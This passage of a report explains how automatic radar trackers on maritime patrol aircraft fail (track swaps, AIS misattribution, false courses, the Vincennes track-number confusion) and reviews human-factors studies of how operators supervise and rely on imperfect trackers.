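Duplicate tracks of one vessel stay the same distance apart on the screen and share a course and speed. The tracks of a tug and its tow, or of two trawlers pulling one net, can look the same, so an operator who deletes a supposed duplicate may remove a real vessel. Leaving a true duplicate in place inflates the vessel count, and the operator may label one track while a colleague keeps watching the other.

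### Wrong course and speed

After a turn, the tracker goes on for a while expecting the vessel to continue as before. Consider a boat travelling north at 10 metres per second, or 19 knots, that turns abruptly east. The tracker corrects its position estimate by 36% of the difference between each plot and the prediction, as in the fishing boat example, and changes its velocity estimate by 0.8 metres per second for every 100 metres of difference. Leaving out measurement errors, the display develops as follows:

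| Time since the turn | Displayed course | Displayed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 000° (north) | 19 knots |
| 20 seconds | 014° | 16 knots |
| 40 seconds | 044° | 14 knots |
| 60 seconds | 071° | 15 knots |
| 80 seconds | 084° | 18 knots |

The boat has been heading due east at 19 knots the whole time. Its plots stay within 255 metres of the prediction, inside the 303-metre gate, so the tracker keeps the track. To the operator, the boat appears to slow down and make a wide, gentle turn. If the crew use the display at 40 seconds to project the boat's position ten minutes ahead, they will be wrong by more than four kilometres. A tracker that runs several motion models side by side recovers faster, but still needs a few plots to detect the turn.

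Errors in the aircraft's heading also distort speed. A constant heading error makes every fixed object seem to move at right angles to the aircraft's course, at a speed equal to the aircraft's speed multiplied by the error in radians. An error of half a degree at 200 knots produces a false speed of 1.7 knots, so a stationary boat can appear to be under way. The operator can detect the error by looking at an oil platform or a moored buoy, which will show the same movement. The movement reverses when the aircraft flies the opposite course.

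### Radar tracks with the wrong AIS identity

Matching AIS reports to radar tracks is difficult because the two differ in age and accuracy. Large ships under way broadcast every few seconds, but the simpler sets on small craft may broadcast only every 30 seconds, or every three minutes when moving slowly. A high-flying aircraft also receives AIS from a very wide area, where ships too far apart to receive one another's signals transmit at the same moment and block each other's reports. If the last report from a ship moving at 15 knots is a minute old, the ship has since moved 460 metres.

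A shifted radar picture can then lead the software to give a ship's name to the wrong vessel. Suppose a cargo ship is broadcasting AIS 50 kilometres from the aircraft, and a boat without AIS is travelling on the same course 440 metres to its left. A heading error of half a degree moves both radar tracks 440 metres to the right. The software gives the ship's name to the boat because the boat's track falls on the ship's AIS position, while the ship's track is 440 metres to the right of it.

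The operator sees one named track and one unnamed track, as in a correct picture. The boat no longer attracts attention, and the crew may spend time investigating the cargo ship. Other tracks in the same direction will also lie to the right of their AIS positions, but an operator who looks only at this pair will miss that clue.

Some AIS reports are false. A vessel can broadcast another vessel's identity or a false position, and interference with satellite navigation can make ships report the wrong position unintentionally. If the false position is in empty water, the operator sees an AIS report with no radar track there and a radar track with no AIS report somewhere else. Both can also occur when no report is false, because the radar may miss a small vessel and many small vessels carry no AIS. If the false position is close to another vessel, the software may join the AIS report to that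 vessel's radar track, which hides the mismatch from the operator.

### A track swap, scan by scan

Suppose the operator has identified the fishing boat by camera and labelled its track. The boat is heading north-east at 11 knots, and an unidentified second boat is approaching it from the north, heading south-east at the same speed. Both move east at the same rate, so only their north-south positions matter. When they are 80 metres apart, the boats run side by side for one scan, then turn away from each other without crossing.

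The radar software merges echoes less than 100 metres apart into one plot. Each separate plot falls exactly on its boat. Positions in the table are in metres north (+) or south (−) of the midpoint between the boats.

| Scan | Fishing boat | Second boat | Plots | Labelled track predicts | Unnamed track predicts | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80 | +80 | −80 and +80 | −80 | +80 | Each track takes its own boat's plot |
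| 2 | −40 | +40 | 0 | −40 | +40 | Labelled track takes the merged plot; unnamed track coasts |
| 3 | −40 | +40 | 0 | +18 | 0 | Unnamed track takes the merged plot; labelled track coasts |
| 4 | −80 | +80 | −80 and +80 | +61 | −40 | Each track takes the other boat's plot |
| 5 | −120 | +120 | −120 and +120 | +112 | −98 | The tracks remain swapped |
| 6 | −160 | +160 | −160 and +160 | +160 | −151 | The tracks remain swapped |

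The tracker swaps the two boats on scan 4. It predicts their positions as if both had held their courses, which puts the labelled track north of the other one. The second boat's plot is 19 metres from the labelled track's predicted position, while the fishing boat's own plot is 141 metres away. Choosing the best combination for both tracks makes no difference, because the swapped pairing fits each of them better.

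Track quality does not reveal the error. With the scoring method described earlier, the wrong pairing on scan 4 adds 6.1 points to the two tracks combined, while the right pairing would have added only 4.5. Each track gains about 11 points from scan 2 to scan 6, compared with about 15 for an undisturbed track, so the only trace of the error is one missed scan on each track. After that, both scores climb at the normal rate because each track is following a real boat that the radar detects well.

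A tracker that keeps several hypotheses open would retain the correct pairing for a few scans, but later plots would continue to make the wrong pairing look more likely, because it involves no turns. Identifying the correct pairing would take other kinds of information, such as the length of each boat in a radar image, an AIS report or another look with the camera.

The trails of two boats cross on the operator's screen, and the fishing boat's label moves to the second boat, which is heading north-east. An operator who watched them cross has reason to doubt the label, but one who looks a minute later sees only two smooth tracks, one of them identified. Ten minutes later the boats are about five kilometres apart, and a patrol vessel sent to inspect the fishing boat will intercept the other one.

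The tracker would have been right if the boats had held their courses and crossed. It can also make the opposite mistake, because measurement errors can make two crossing boats look as if they had turned away from each other.

### Trading one failure for another

Designers can make any one of these failures rarer, but doing so usually makes another more common. A wider gate helps the tracker keep boats that turn, but on the earlier figures, doubling the gate's radius raises the chance that it contains a false plot from 13% to 44% on each scan. A wider gate also admits more plots from neighbouring vessels, so the tracker swaps boats more often.

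The rule for opening a track works the same way. Requiring two plots in three scans instead of three in four would cut the average time to open a track on a boat with a detection probability of 0.4 from 137 seconds to 64. But it would also raise the share of isolated false plots that grow into tracks from 5% to 25%, and the number of false tracks in the rough patch described above from 20 to about 100. Letting tracks coast longer before deletion leaves more of them on the screen with large gates, where they can pick up another vessel's plots.

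Crews are most likely to complain about the failures they can see. A designer who responds to complaints about clutter on the screen may therefore cause more missing and late tracks, which crews are less likely to notice.

### Track numbers on the USS Vincennes

A crew can also misidentify a target when the tracker is working correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people aboard, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, and several of them believed it was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing normally along its assigned air route. The case comes from shipboard air defence rather than airborne surveillance, and the crew had only seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and firing.

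The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically and identified each track by a four-digit number. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened to the numbers, in Greenwich time:

- **06:47:** Vincennes detected the airliner and reported it to other ships over a data link as track 4474.
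- **06:48:** USS Sides, a frigate nearby, reported the same aircraft as track 4131, and this became its number on Vincennes too.
- **06:51:** HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.
- **06:52:** An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and so had the friendly aircraft's data on the console: a range of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Forty seconds later the system dropped that track.
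- **06:54:** The captain turned the firing key.

Two ships had assigned different track numbers to the same aircraft. Once one number was chosen, the other could be given to a different aircraft. Fox and colleagues point out that a computer can easily reassign track numbers, but a person may remember a number as belonging to a particular target.

*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, makes this confusion central to its explanation. In it, the captain asks for an update on 4474 and is told that the track is descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet that then held the number. The 1988 investigation does not give this explanation. It found that 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once during the engagement, and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. This rules out a swap by the system, but someone may still have asked about the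 airliner by its old number.

The investigators never fully explained the reports of descent. The most insistent came from the tactical information coordinator, who announced a falling altitude over the internal voice circuit after the airliner had come within about 15 miles. The investigators suggested that he had read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or had confused range with altitude on his console. By their timeline, the system had dropped track number 4474 by about the time these reports began, so the old number is an unlikely source for them. Other operators remembered a descent when the airliner was still 20 to 25 miles away. A mix-up of track numbers fits those memories better, though the investigators had to estimate some of the times.

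*The Vicennes incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School paper, uses the investigation's unclassified data to examine whether exchanged numbers could account for the confusion over altitude. In his endorsement of the 1988 report, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude had settled the decision to fire, while the head of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

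The crew first took the airliner for an F-14 for a reason other than the track numbers. The Department of Defense report traces the mistake to separate equipment that sent radio signals to aircraft and displayed the identification codes they returned. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but the equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport until someone changed its range setting by hand. It probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed that code to the airliner.

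The tracker had followed the right aircraft throughout, and its recorded data showed a civilian code and a rising altitude. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. They recommended that the Navy find a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected track automatically.

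## What work does the tracker leave to the operator?

The tracker on the Vincennes followed the airliner correctly, but the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves and got it wrong. The operator on a maritime patrol aircraft also has to make the decisions that depend on information the tracker lacks, as well as correct the tracker's mistakes.

### Eight supervisory tasks

| Task | What the operator has to judge | Evidence that can help |
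|---|---|---|
| Choose what to track | Which areas and vessels deserve the radar's time | Orders, charts, known routes and fishing grounds |
| Start missed tracks | Whether a few faint plots come from one vessel | Plots from several scans, a camera |
| Check associations | Whether a track still follows the same vessel | The track's trail, the vessel's length in a radar image |
| Repair swaps and duplicates | Which label belongs to which vessel, or whether two tracks follow one vessel | AIS, a camera, the distance between the tracks over time |
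| Delete false tracks | Whether a track follows waves or a small boat | The state of the sea, how steadily the track moves |
| Change settings | Whether fewer false tracks are worth later real ones | The purpose of the flight, conditions in each area |
| Attach identities | Whether the evidence is good enough to name a vessel | AIS, a camera, a radio call |
| Decide which tracks matter | Which vessel to investigate or report first | The vessel's position, speed and behaviour |

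Most of these judgements need information that the plots don't provide. Suppose two faint plots appear close together in rough water. If they come from a boat with a detection probability of 0.4, the tracker takes a little over two minutes on average to open a track. An operator who knows that small boats fish there at that hour could reasonably start one at once. The operator would have reason to wait if the same plots appeared over a shoal where waves often break.

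In *Requirements for VICTORIA Class Fire Control System*, Lamoureux and Colbert (2014) describe similar work on Canadian submarines. They interviewed nine specialists about the job of the sensor analysis coordinator, who maintains the picture of surrounding vessels. A submerged submarine relies mainly on sonar, which often gives a vessel's direction but not its distance, so association is harder than with radar. The coordinator nevertheless does most of the tasks in the table.

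Coordinators put an incoming torpedo first and, in peacetime, fishing vessels second, because they drift and their nets can endanger the submarine. Merchant ships and ferries come last because they behave predictably. Within this order, faster or closer vessels get more attention, and the mission can move any vessel to the top. The track quality score reflects none of these priorities. A ferry that the radar detects on every scan has an excellent score even if it needs no attention, and the boat that matters to a fisheries patrol may have a poor one.

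The coordinators also correct swaps, in which the submarine's system gives each track number to the wrong vessel. These can happen when two vessels' bearings cross. The coordinator assumes that a vessel on a straight course will stay on it, listens to the sonar operators' reports, and exchanges the numbers if necessary. The same assumption caused the tracker to swap the two fishing boats in the earlier example, so an operator who relied on it alone would have approved the error. The sonar operators supply independent evidence, such as the number of blades on a vessel's propeller.

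Coordinators remove a track only when the vessel is moving away, and they ask permission first. An aircraft operator could hardly ask permission for each of the 20 or so false tracks in a rough patch of sea.

Coordinators spend much of their time typing in information from other sensors. Some write reports on paper and enter them when they have time, so the display can lag behind what the crew knows. Crews refer to contacts by letters while the system uses numbers, and operators had written the conversion on the console in grease pencil. Lamoureux and Colbert considered this conversion especially prone to error. A more accurate tracker would not remove any of these difficulties, because none of them comes from its calculations.

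### How many targets can one person handle?

In 1950, New York University tested operators in a full-scale model of a Navy early-warning aircraft, which had a radar display but no automatic tracker. *Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance* (Lefford and Taubman, 1950) reports results from four naval officers, who each completed four half-hour runs. Fifteen simulated aircraft appeared one after another, flying straight at 100 to 600 knots. The officer had to announce each new aircraft immediately, then report the range, bearing, course and speed of every target as often as possible.

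The officers took an average of six seconds to detect and report a new target when the display was empty, and 81 seconds when it already showed 14 targets. Lefford and Taubman concluded that one operator could handle no more than 11 targets if each new one had to be reported within a minute. Updating every target once a minute was harder, and the officers could not do it with eight targets.

Officers' estimates of range and bearing stayed accurate as targets accumulated, with typical errors of about 2.5 miles and 1.8 degrees. Beyond ten targets, though, they began to confuse the targets' numbers and report new arrivals in the wrong order. Their speed estimates were poor throughout, averaging 130 knots too low. A tracker can take over estimating speed, but the operator still has to notice new vessels and remember which is which, and officers did this less well as the load grew.

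The 81-second average is uncertain because it comes from at most 16 detections, and the times varied widely. Fatigue may also explain part of the delay, since the fifteenth target always arrived 20 minutes into the run, when the officers were tired. The officers had naval experience and worked in a realistic aircraft cabin, but they were following fast aircraft by eye. The study therefore shows what happens as a display fills up, but its limit of 11 targets does not carry over to vessels that are tracked automatically.

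The university then tested a whole crew in the same laboratory. *Experimental Methods of Evaluating a System* (Chapman, 1951) describes practice sessions in which up to four officers watched radar displays while others collected and sent out their information. In the autumn of 1950, the crew sent slightly fewer than five reports a minute, and about three and a half minutes passed between reports on the same target. In eight sessions the following January, the average time to detect a new target ranged from one to three minutes.

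Lefford and Taubman had counted range and bearing separately, so the lone officer's 11 reports a minute amounted to five or six complete positions. The crew therefore sent out about as much information as the lone officer had. Speaking time was one thing that limited the crew, because each position report took between 5.5 and 8.5 seconds, and five of them would fill about half of every minute. The comparison is rough because Chapman's sessions were loosely controlled, with varying procedures and target loads, and Chapman offered the results only as a general range.

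About 83% of the crew's reports in January 1951 gave positions, another 10% gave courses and speeds, and only 6% assessed what the targets were or what they meant. A modern tracker and data link can supply nearly all the positions, courses and speeds, which leaves the operator with the assessments.

A 1973 laboratory simulation was closer to the present job. In *Performance Prediction in a Single-Operator Simulated Surveillance System*, participants watched a radar display for targets entering an area, started automatic tracking of each one, and restarted it when the system lost a track. The researchers varied five features of the system and measured their effects on two aspects of performance. They fitted a 21-term equation, with a constant and a term for each feature, each feature's square, and each product of two different features.

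The equation's terms for pairs of features matter because one feature's effect may depend on another. For example, more targets might add little work when the tracker is dependable but a lot when it often loses tracks. Testing five features at three values each would take 243 combinations, so the researchers tested only some of them and used the equation to estimate the rest. They found evidence that performance depended on complex relationships among the features. The maximum number of targets an operator can handle therefore changes with the tracker and the task, so a single figure would be misleading.

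The simulation included two duties that operators have today, starting tracks and restarting lost ones. It ran faster than real time, so participants saw more events per minute than they would on a patrol of slow vessels. Their job was narrower than an airborne operator's because they did not have to repair swaps or decide what a vessel was doing.

Experience also makes a difference. Allen, McGeorge and colleagues (2004), in *Attention and expertise in multiple target tracking*, compared professional radar operators with undergraduates. Participants had to pick out certain moving objects among others that moved at random, follow them, and respond when the experimenters tested one. They did this task on its own and then while sorting digits into categories. Half of them started sorting before they had picked out the targets, and the other half started afterwards.

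The operators did better than the students in every condition. Following the targets required attention in both groups, but picking them out seemed to require it only among the students. A trained operator may therefore find the vessels of interest with little effort and still lose them when another task intervenes. The experiment could not show whether radar work had improved the operators' ability or people with that ability had become radar operators. It also took place in a laboratory, where participants watched moving objects and had no tracker to supervise.

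Checking that labels are still on the right vessels is a separate difficulty. *Tracking multiple independent targets*, which introduced this kind of experiment, proposes that people follow objects with a small number of mental pointers, each attached to one object. *The Predictive utility of the model of multiple identity tracking*, which concerns air traffic control, uses a model in which a person can follow four or five positions at once but has to identify objects one at a time. While the person identifies one object, the positions of the others become less certain, especially if they are moving fast. The tracker largely removes the need to remember positions, but the operator still has to check the labels one at a time.

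### How long does an error wait for a check?

An illustrative calculation shows what this means for supervision. Suppose an operator has 100 tracks and spends six seconds checking each one:

- One complete pass takes 100 × 6 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes.
- An error that arises at a random moment waits between zero and ten minutes for the next check, or five minutes on average.

In five minutes, the two boats in the earlier swap would move about 2.4 kilometres apart. If radio calls and other duties took up half of the operator's time, a pass would take 20 minutes and the average wait would double to ten.

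The calculation also assumes that every check reveals the error. In a six-second look at a swapped track, the operator may see only a smooth trail and a good quality score. If each check had a 50% chance of revealing the error, the operator would need two checks on average, and the average wait in the original example would rise from 5 minutes to 15.

An operator can reduce the wait for important tracks by checking them more often. Suppose ten of the 100 tracks matter most and the operator checks each of those every two minutes. This takes 60 seconds out of every 120, leaving half the time for the other 90 tracks:

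| Tracks | Time between checks | Average wait for a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 priority tracks | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90 other tracks | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |

The average delay before the operator reaches an error rises from 5 minutes to 8.2 across all 100 tracks, but is only one minute on the important tracks. This is worthwhile if the operator has chosen the right ten. If a swap moves a priority label to another boat, though, the operator will keep checking the wrong boat every two minutes and the original boat only every 18.

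A steady routine is also better suited to finding long-lasting errors than brief ones. During a ten-minute pass, the operator has only about a 13% chance of checking a false track that lasts 80 seconds, and most such tracks disappear without help. A swap or a wrong AIS identity can last for the rest of the flight, so checking for those errors is more useful. Checking existing tracks will not reveal a vessel that has no track.

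### When the operator sees only finished tracks

In *Lessons Learned from Application of Software Agent and Decision Support Technologies*, McFadden, a researcher at a Canadian defence institute, described how automation changes jobs in a warship's operations room. In McFadden's account, sensor operators traditionally search the incoming data, detect and track possible targets, and report them. A track supervisor adds these reports to the ship's tactical display, updates positions and decides which reports concern the same target. Both have to examine the evidence to do their jobs.

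After automation, the sensor operator monitors a system that detects, tracks and provisionally classifies targets. The operator looks at the underlying data if necessary, removes false alarms and passes on the rest. The track supervisor monitors software that combines the results with information from other sources. The supervisor may still be able to see each sensor's results, but the job no longer requires evaluating them. How often either person checks the underlying data or sensor results will depend on how much effort it takes and how much they trust the system.

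McFadden's main concern is that the operator will concentrate on what the system has found and overlook what it has missed. A display of finished tracks shows only what the tracker has accepted as a target. The operator can click on a doubtful track and examine its history, but a boat whose plots never satisfied the rule for opening a track doesn't appear on the display at all, even though its plots may have appeared several times in the radar data.

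The institute also commissioned a review from Klein Associates, a firm that studied decision-making in US military systems, and the reviewers deliberately looked for problems. McFadden reports their argument that experts learn to recognise a target partly by seeing many things that are not targets. An operator who rarely examines raw data would get less practice at this and be less able to spot an anomaly or take over if the automation failed. New operators would learn more slowly. The reviewers also noted that a spoken report reaches the whole team, while a transfer between computers reaches only its intended recipient.

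These concerns about ships are based on reasoning, and the review did not measure their effect on a crew. However, McFadden acknowledges that an operator who handles large amounts of data by hand is also unlikely to notice anomalies, and the confusion among Lefford and Taubman's officers supports this. A tracker can free time for finding weak targets, as it did in McFadden's laboratory studies, although participants in those studies knew how many targets to look for and an operator on patrol does not.

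Merging jobs could make the problem worse. McFadden warns that if the track supervisor's role disappears, judging the sensor results may fall to a junior sensor operator or to a senior officer with no time for it. A patrol aircraft has few consoles, so one person may already hold several of these roles. That operator's ability to detect the tracker's omissions depends partly on the display. If it shows plots beneath the tracks, the operator can at least see where the radar has been receiving echoes that the tracker has not used.

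### Dividing the work

Wylie, Dick and Mackie tried to work out, task by task, what designers of military surveillance systems should automate. Wylie, Dick and Mackie (1975), in *Toward a Methodology for Man-Machine Function Allocation*, divided surveillance into 13 broad functions and most of these into smaller tasks. They rated each task from 1 to 9 according to how much it needed an operator:

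- **1 to 3:** Automate the task, because machines do it well and human memory or calculation limits performance.
- **4 to 6:** Keep the operator involved, possibly with help from a computer.
- **7 to 9:** Give the operator an extensive role, because automation has failed or is likely to.

The ratings drew on the history of several large systems, tests of operators, experiments, and research on how people process information. Tracking received a 2 and detecting tracks a 3. Detecting transients (brief events) and deciding which features belong to which target each received an 8. This last task resembles matching a camera view, a radar image and an AIS report to the right track.

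A low rating still left the operator some work. Wylie and colleagues expected an experienced person to review automatic tracking, because people learn with experience how the system behaves and what targets are likely to do, which helps them detect errors. They also had doubts about reducing complicated decisions to single numbers, and hoped the ratings would provoke argument.

Some of the high ratings are out of date. In 1975, Wylie and colleagues knew of no automatic system that could match features to targets adequately when many were present. Software now routinely matches AIS reports to radar tracks, though it can fail, as in the earlier example of the cargo ship. The transformer that Sweeney and colleagues tested on simulated radar images suggests that machines are also getting better at detecting faint echoes.

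The ratings suggest that the operator should look for a small boat's first few echoes in clutter, because they come and go like a transient. Once the plots form a steady pattern, the tracker should follow the boat and the operator should review the track. For this, the operator needs a display that shows the faint echoes, which a track supervisor may not have. Searching also takes a lot of time. The rough patch in the earlier example produces about 50 false plots on every scan, too many for any operator to consider separately, so even someone good at recognising a faint boat may be unable to search the whole patch.

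Allen and Kessel's principle is that each detector, human or machine, should have a responsibility that matches its ability. A designer who follows it has to compare the tracker with the operator in the conditions of a particular task, so the right division of work can differ between calm and rough water.

Take some invented figures. In calm water, the tracker finds 95% of small boats and an operator studying the plots finds 80%, so the tracker should have the main responsibility. In the rough patch, the tracker finds 40% and the operator 60%, so the operator should take the lead there. The result then depends on how the two work together:

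| Arrangement in the rough patch | Share of small boats found |
|---|---|
| Tracker alone | 40% |
| Operator reviews the tracker's tracks and wrongly deletes one real boat in ten | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |
| Operator searches the plots alone | 60% |
| Both search, and their misses are unrelated | 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 76% |

An operator who only reviews finished tracks can remove false ones but cannot raise the share of boats found above the tracker's 40%, which is McFadden's concern. An operator who also searches separately can raise the share, though probably not to the 76% expected if the operator and tracker missed boats independently. Both depend on the same weak echoes, so they will tend to miss the same boats, and the true figure would be closer to 60%.

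The operator's 60% also depends on having time to study the patch, and the New York University officers took far longer to notice a new target once their display had filled up. A designer would have to measure the operator's performance with the usual number of tracks on the screen and the usual interruptions. If the figure then fell to 30%, the tracker would regain the main responsibility under the principle, even though the operator is better at the task when free to concentrate. The crew could restore the operator's advantage by changing the division of work during the flight, with someone else taking the radio for a few minutes while the aircraft passes the rough patch.

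## How do people use an unreliable tracker, and why do they miss its errors?

However a crew divides the work, the operator has to decide which vessels to leave to the tracker and how often to check its work. The most direct evidence on both decisions comes from laboratory experiments that McFadden and colleagues ran in Toronto with a simulated tracker. They varied how well the tracker worked, measured how much people used it, and counted the errors that nobody corrected.

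### The simulated task

*Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998) describes two of these experiments. The participant's own ship was at the centre of a round display, and a table beside the display listed the latest plots by direction, distance and strength. Every 40 seconds, a new set of plots replaced the old one. The participant used a mouse to match plots to existing tracks and start tracks on new vessels, and had to ignore noise. Up to eight vessels were present at once, along with about six noise plots. Noise plots were always weak, but so were the plots from some vessels, so the participant could not always tell them apart by strength alone.

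The participant could hand any track to the tracker, which was simpler than those on patrol aircraft. It searched an ellipse around the vessel's last position, without predicting the next one, and chose the most probable plot. If no plot was good enough, an X appeared on the track. The participant could then take the track back, match it to a plot by hand, and return it to the tracker.

Eight people took part in the first experiment, five of them military personnel. After four or five training sessions, each completed a series of 20-minute runs. The researchers made four versions of the tracker by changing the size of the ellipse that served as its gate. One had such a small gate that it could not follow any moving vessel. The other three could correctly follow 53%, 70% and 78% of the vessels that participants gave them. Participants knew that the tracker's quality would vary between runs,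 but not which version they were using.

### How much the tracker helped

With the useless version, participants followed 66% of the vessels, or 5.3 out of eight. With the working versions, participants and the tracker together followed 80%, 89% and 92%. The difference between 89% and 92% was not statistically significant.

Even with the worst working version of the tracker, the tracker and participant together should have been able to follow all eight vessels. The tracker could follow 53% of them, or 4.2, which left 3.8 for a participant who could follow 5.3 by hand. But together they averaged 6.4, partly because participants never noticed some weak vessels and so never handed them to the tracker. The tracker's failures also took extra time to fix, because repairing a track took three steps and matching one by hand took one.

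Spare time did little to increase the number of correct tracks in other conditions, too. The researchers repeated the useless-tracker condition with 50 seconds between updates, ten more than before. At their previous pace, participants should have handled at least one more vessel, but they managed only 0.3 more, and they mistook more noise for vessels. McFadden and colleagues suggest that people dealt with the easy plots first and spent the extra time on the ones that looked most like noise. The vessels had also moved further between updates, which made them harder to match.

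The best version of the tracker left participants with plenty of spare time. They took their last action in each update at 35 seconds on average with the useless version and before 20 seconds with the best one. Missed and lost vessels became rarer as the tracker improved, but the overall rate of misassociations did not change significantly.

### Heavy and light users

On average, participants gave the tracker about as many vessels as it could follow, but individuals differed. Four gave it fewer than it could follow, and four gave it more. The light users started each run by handing over most of their vessels, then relied on the tracker less as the run went on. The heavy users kept handing vessels back to the tracker after it had repeatedly lost them.

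The light users were better at the task by hand, and followed about 20% more vessels than the heavy users when the tracker was useless. The two groups followed similar numbers with any working version, so the tracker made up for the heavy users' weaker manual performance.

Heavy users of the tracker did worse on misassociations, which were most common in the one scenario of the three where vessels passed close to one another. The table shows the percentage of misassociated targets in that scenario, split by whether the person or the tracker was responsible for the track at the time.

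| Tracker version | Heavy users: by hand | Heavy users: by tracker | Light users: by hand | Light users: by tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 2.9% | 0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 53% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 78% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

The total fell from 6.0% with the useless tracker to 3.1% with the best one for the light users, but rose from 2.9% to 11.5% for the heavy users. A better tracker therefore gave the heavy users a less accurate picture of which vessel was which, at least when vessels passed close together.

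These percentages depend on how long errors lasted as well as how often they occurred, because the researchers counted a swapped pair as wrong on every later update. A 20-minute run has 30 updates, so eight vessels give at most 240 positions, and the heavy users' error rate of 10.9% is about 26 wrong positions. A swap makes two tracks wrong at once, so a single swap lasting 13 updates, or just under nine minutes, would produce that rate. A single swap lasting just under two minutes would produce the light users' 2.3%.

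Participants had two ways to notice a swap. Each track had a trail of its last five positions, which often showed an odd kink, and a feedback window showed the tracker's score over the last ten updates, but only when the participant switched to the tracker's own table of plots. The score covered all the tracker's vessels, so a low figure did not show which track was wrong. McFadden and colleagues concluded that the heavy users usually had time to check for errors but had failed to monitor the tracker adequately.

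The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had only four people, and the overall difference between heavy and light users was statistically significant for missed vessels but not for misassociations. Some of the errors counted against the tracker also began when a person matched a plot to the wrong track and then handed that track over.

The light users also gave the tracker fewer opportunities to make mistakes. Average use of the best version was close to 78%, so even if the heavy users gave it every vessel, the light users gave it about 56%. Use differed by at most a factor of 1.8, while error rates differed by a factor of 4.7. The difference in use probably explains only part of the gap in error rates, unless the light users deliberately kept for themselves the vessels that were about to pass close together. The light users may also have caught more errors because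 they understood the task better. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using the tracker from the effect of skill.

### When the tracker got worse

The second experiment tested whether people would give up on a tracker that deteriorated. Twenty people took part, two of them military. Half had to follow six vessels and half eight. Each person used two versions of the tracker for two days each. One version could follow 89% of the vessels and the other 60%. Half of each group used the better version first. The test sessions had no feedback window.

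Combining the two orders gives these averages:

| Vessels to follow | Tracker version | Use of the tracker | Vessels followed by person and tracker | Last action in each 40-second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 89% | 87% | 94% | 15 seconds |
| Six | 60% | 79% | 90% | 25 seconds |
| Eight | 89% | 96% | 92% | 12 seconds |
| Eight | 60% | 84% | 81% | 29 seconds |

Seventeen of the 20 participants used both versions of the tracker to about the same extent. Two who had started with the better version cut their use by half or more when it got worse, and one person's use rose by 30% when it improved. The average differences in use were not statistically significant. Only the group with six vessels and the worse version first had several cautious users, with three of its five members using the tracker less than 75% of the time.

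Participants relied on this 60% version more than those in the first experiment had relied on the 53% and 70% versions, perhaps because its failures were harder to predict. In the first experiment, a small gate caused the tracker to lose certain vessels repeatedly and keep others, so people could learn which ones to hand over to it. In the second, the researchers kept the same gate but raised the minimum probability at which the tracker would accept a plot. The tracker might then lose almost any vessel on one update and follow it on the next. Losses in sea clutter are often similarly irregular, so an airborne operator may also find it difficult to choose which vessels to leave to the tracker.

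The second experiment used scenarios designed to keep vessels apart, and misassociations were rare. Its results therefore concern people's willingness to use a poor tracker and add almost nothing about missed swaps.

### Why people accept a poor tracker

Earlier experiments had suggested that people abandon automation they consider unreliable. McFadden and colleagues explain the difference with a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated industrial process. Their use of an automatic controller depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in doing the job themselves. Someone who expects to lose three out of eight vessels when tracking by hand has good reason to use a tracker that also loses some.

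Participants could also correct the tracker whenever they chose, so handing over a vessel carried little risk. Whether it saved time depended on how long the extra steps took. Let m be the time needed to match a plot to a track by hand, c the time needed to take a track back or hand it over, and r the probability that the tracker follows the vessel on a given update. If the participant repairs every failure and returns the track, using the tracker saves time when:

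- (1 − r)(m + 2c) < m

For the 60% tracker, this holds if c is less than three-quarters of m. Handing over a track took a couple of clicks, while matching a plot could take several seconds of comparing positions in the table with those on the display. So the condition was probably met, and people who kept using the 60% tracker were behaving reasonably.

The same reasoning can explain why people ignore good automation. McFadden and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Kirlik in which participants flew a simulated helicopter, supervised four others and occasionally typed in strings of commands. Kirlik expected them to switch on the autopilot while they typed, but none did, because engaging it usually took longer than the typing itself. McFadden and colleagues add that people may avoid automation when they will have to answer for its decisions or do not understand how it makes them. Both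 reasons could apply to an operator who reports a vessel's identity to a fisheries authority.

On a patrol aircraft there are too many vessels to track by hand, so the operator would have to depend on even a mediocre tracker. The Toronto participants had at most eight vessels, a plain display, and no radio calls or reports. Only seven of the 28 people in the two experiments were military. The results are good evidence that people will rely on an imperfect tracker when the alternative is worse, but not of how often a trained crew would miss a swap.

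### Adding automatic detection

In both experiments, the participant had to find each vessel before the tracker could follow it. McFadden and McManus (1997), in *Comparison of Performance on a Simulated Target Tracking Task*, tested a version that could also start tracks. This version was more like the trackers on patrol aircraft, and participants could no longer reserve some vessels to track by hand. Their role was therefore closer to monitoring, although they needed fewer actions to correct an error.

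The researchers compared three arrangements: the original optional tracker, the new system with its detection threshold set too high to start any tracks, and the new system with a threshold that started tracks on vessels but never on noise. The percentage of vessels followed and the response time were the same in all three. With automatic detection switched on, participants missed fewer vessels than with the original tracker but accepted more false tracks. The software started no tracks on noise, so the extra false tracks must have come from the participants, possibly because they had more time to search among the weak plots.

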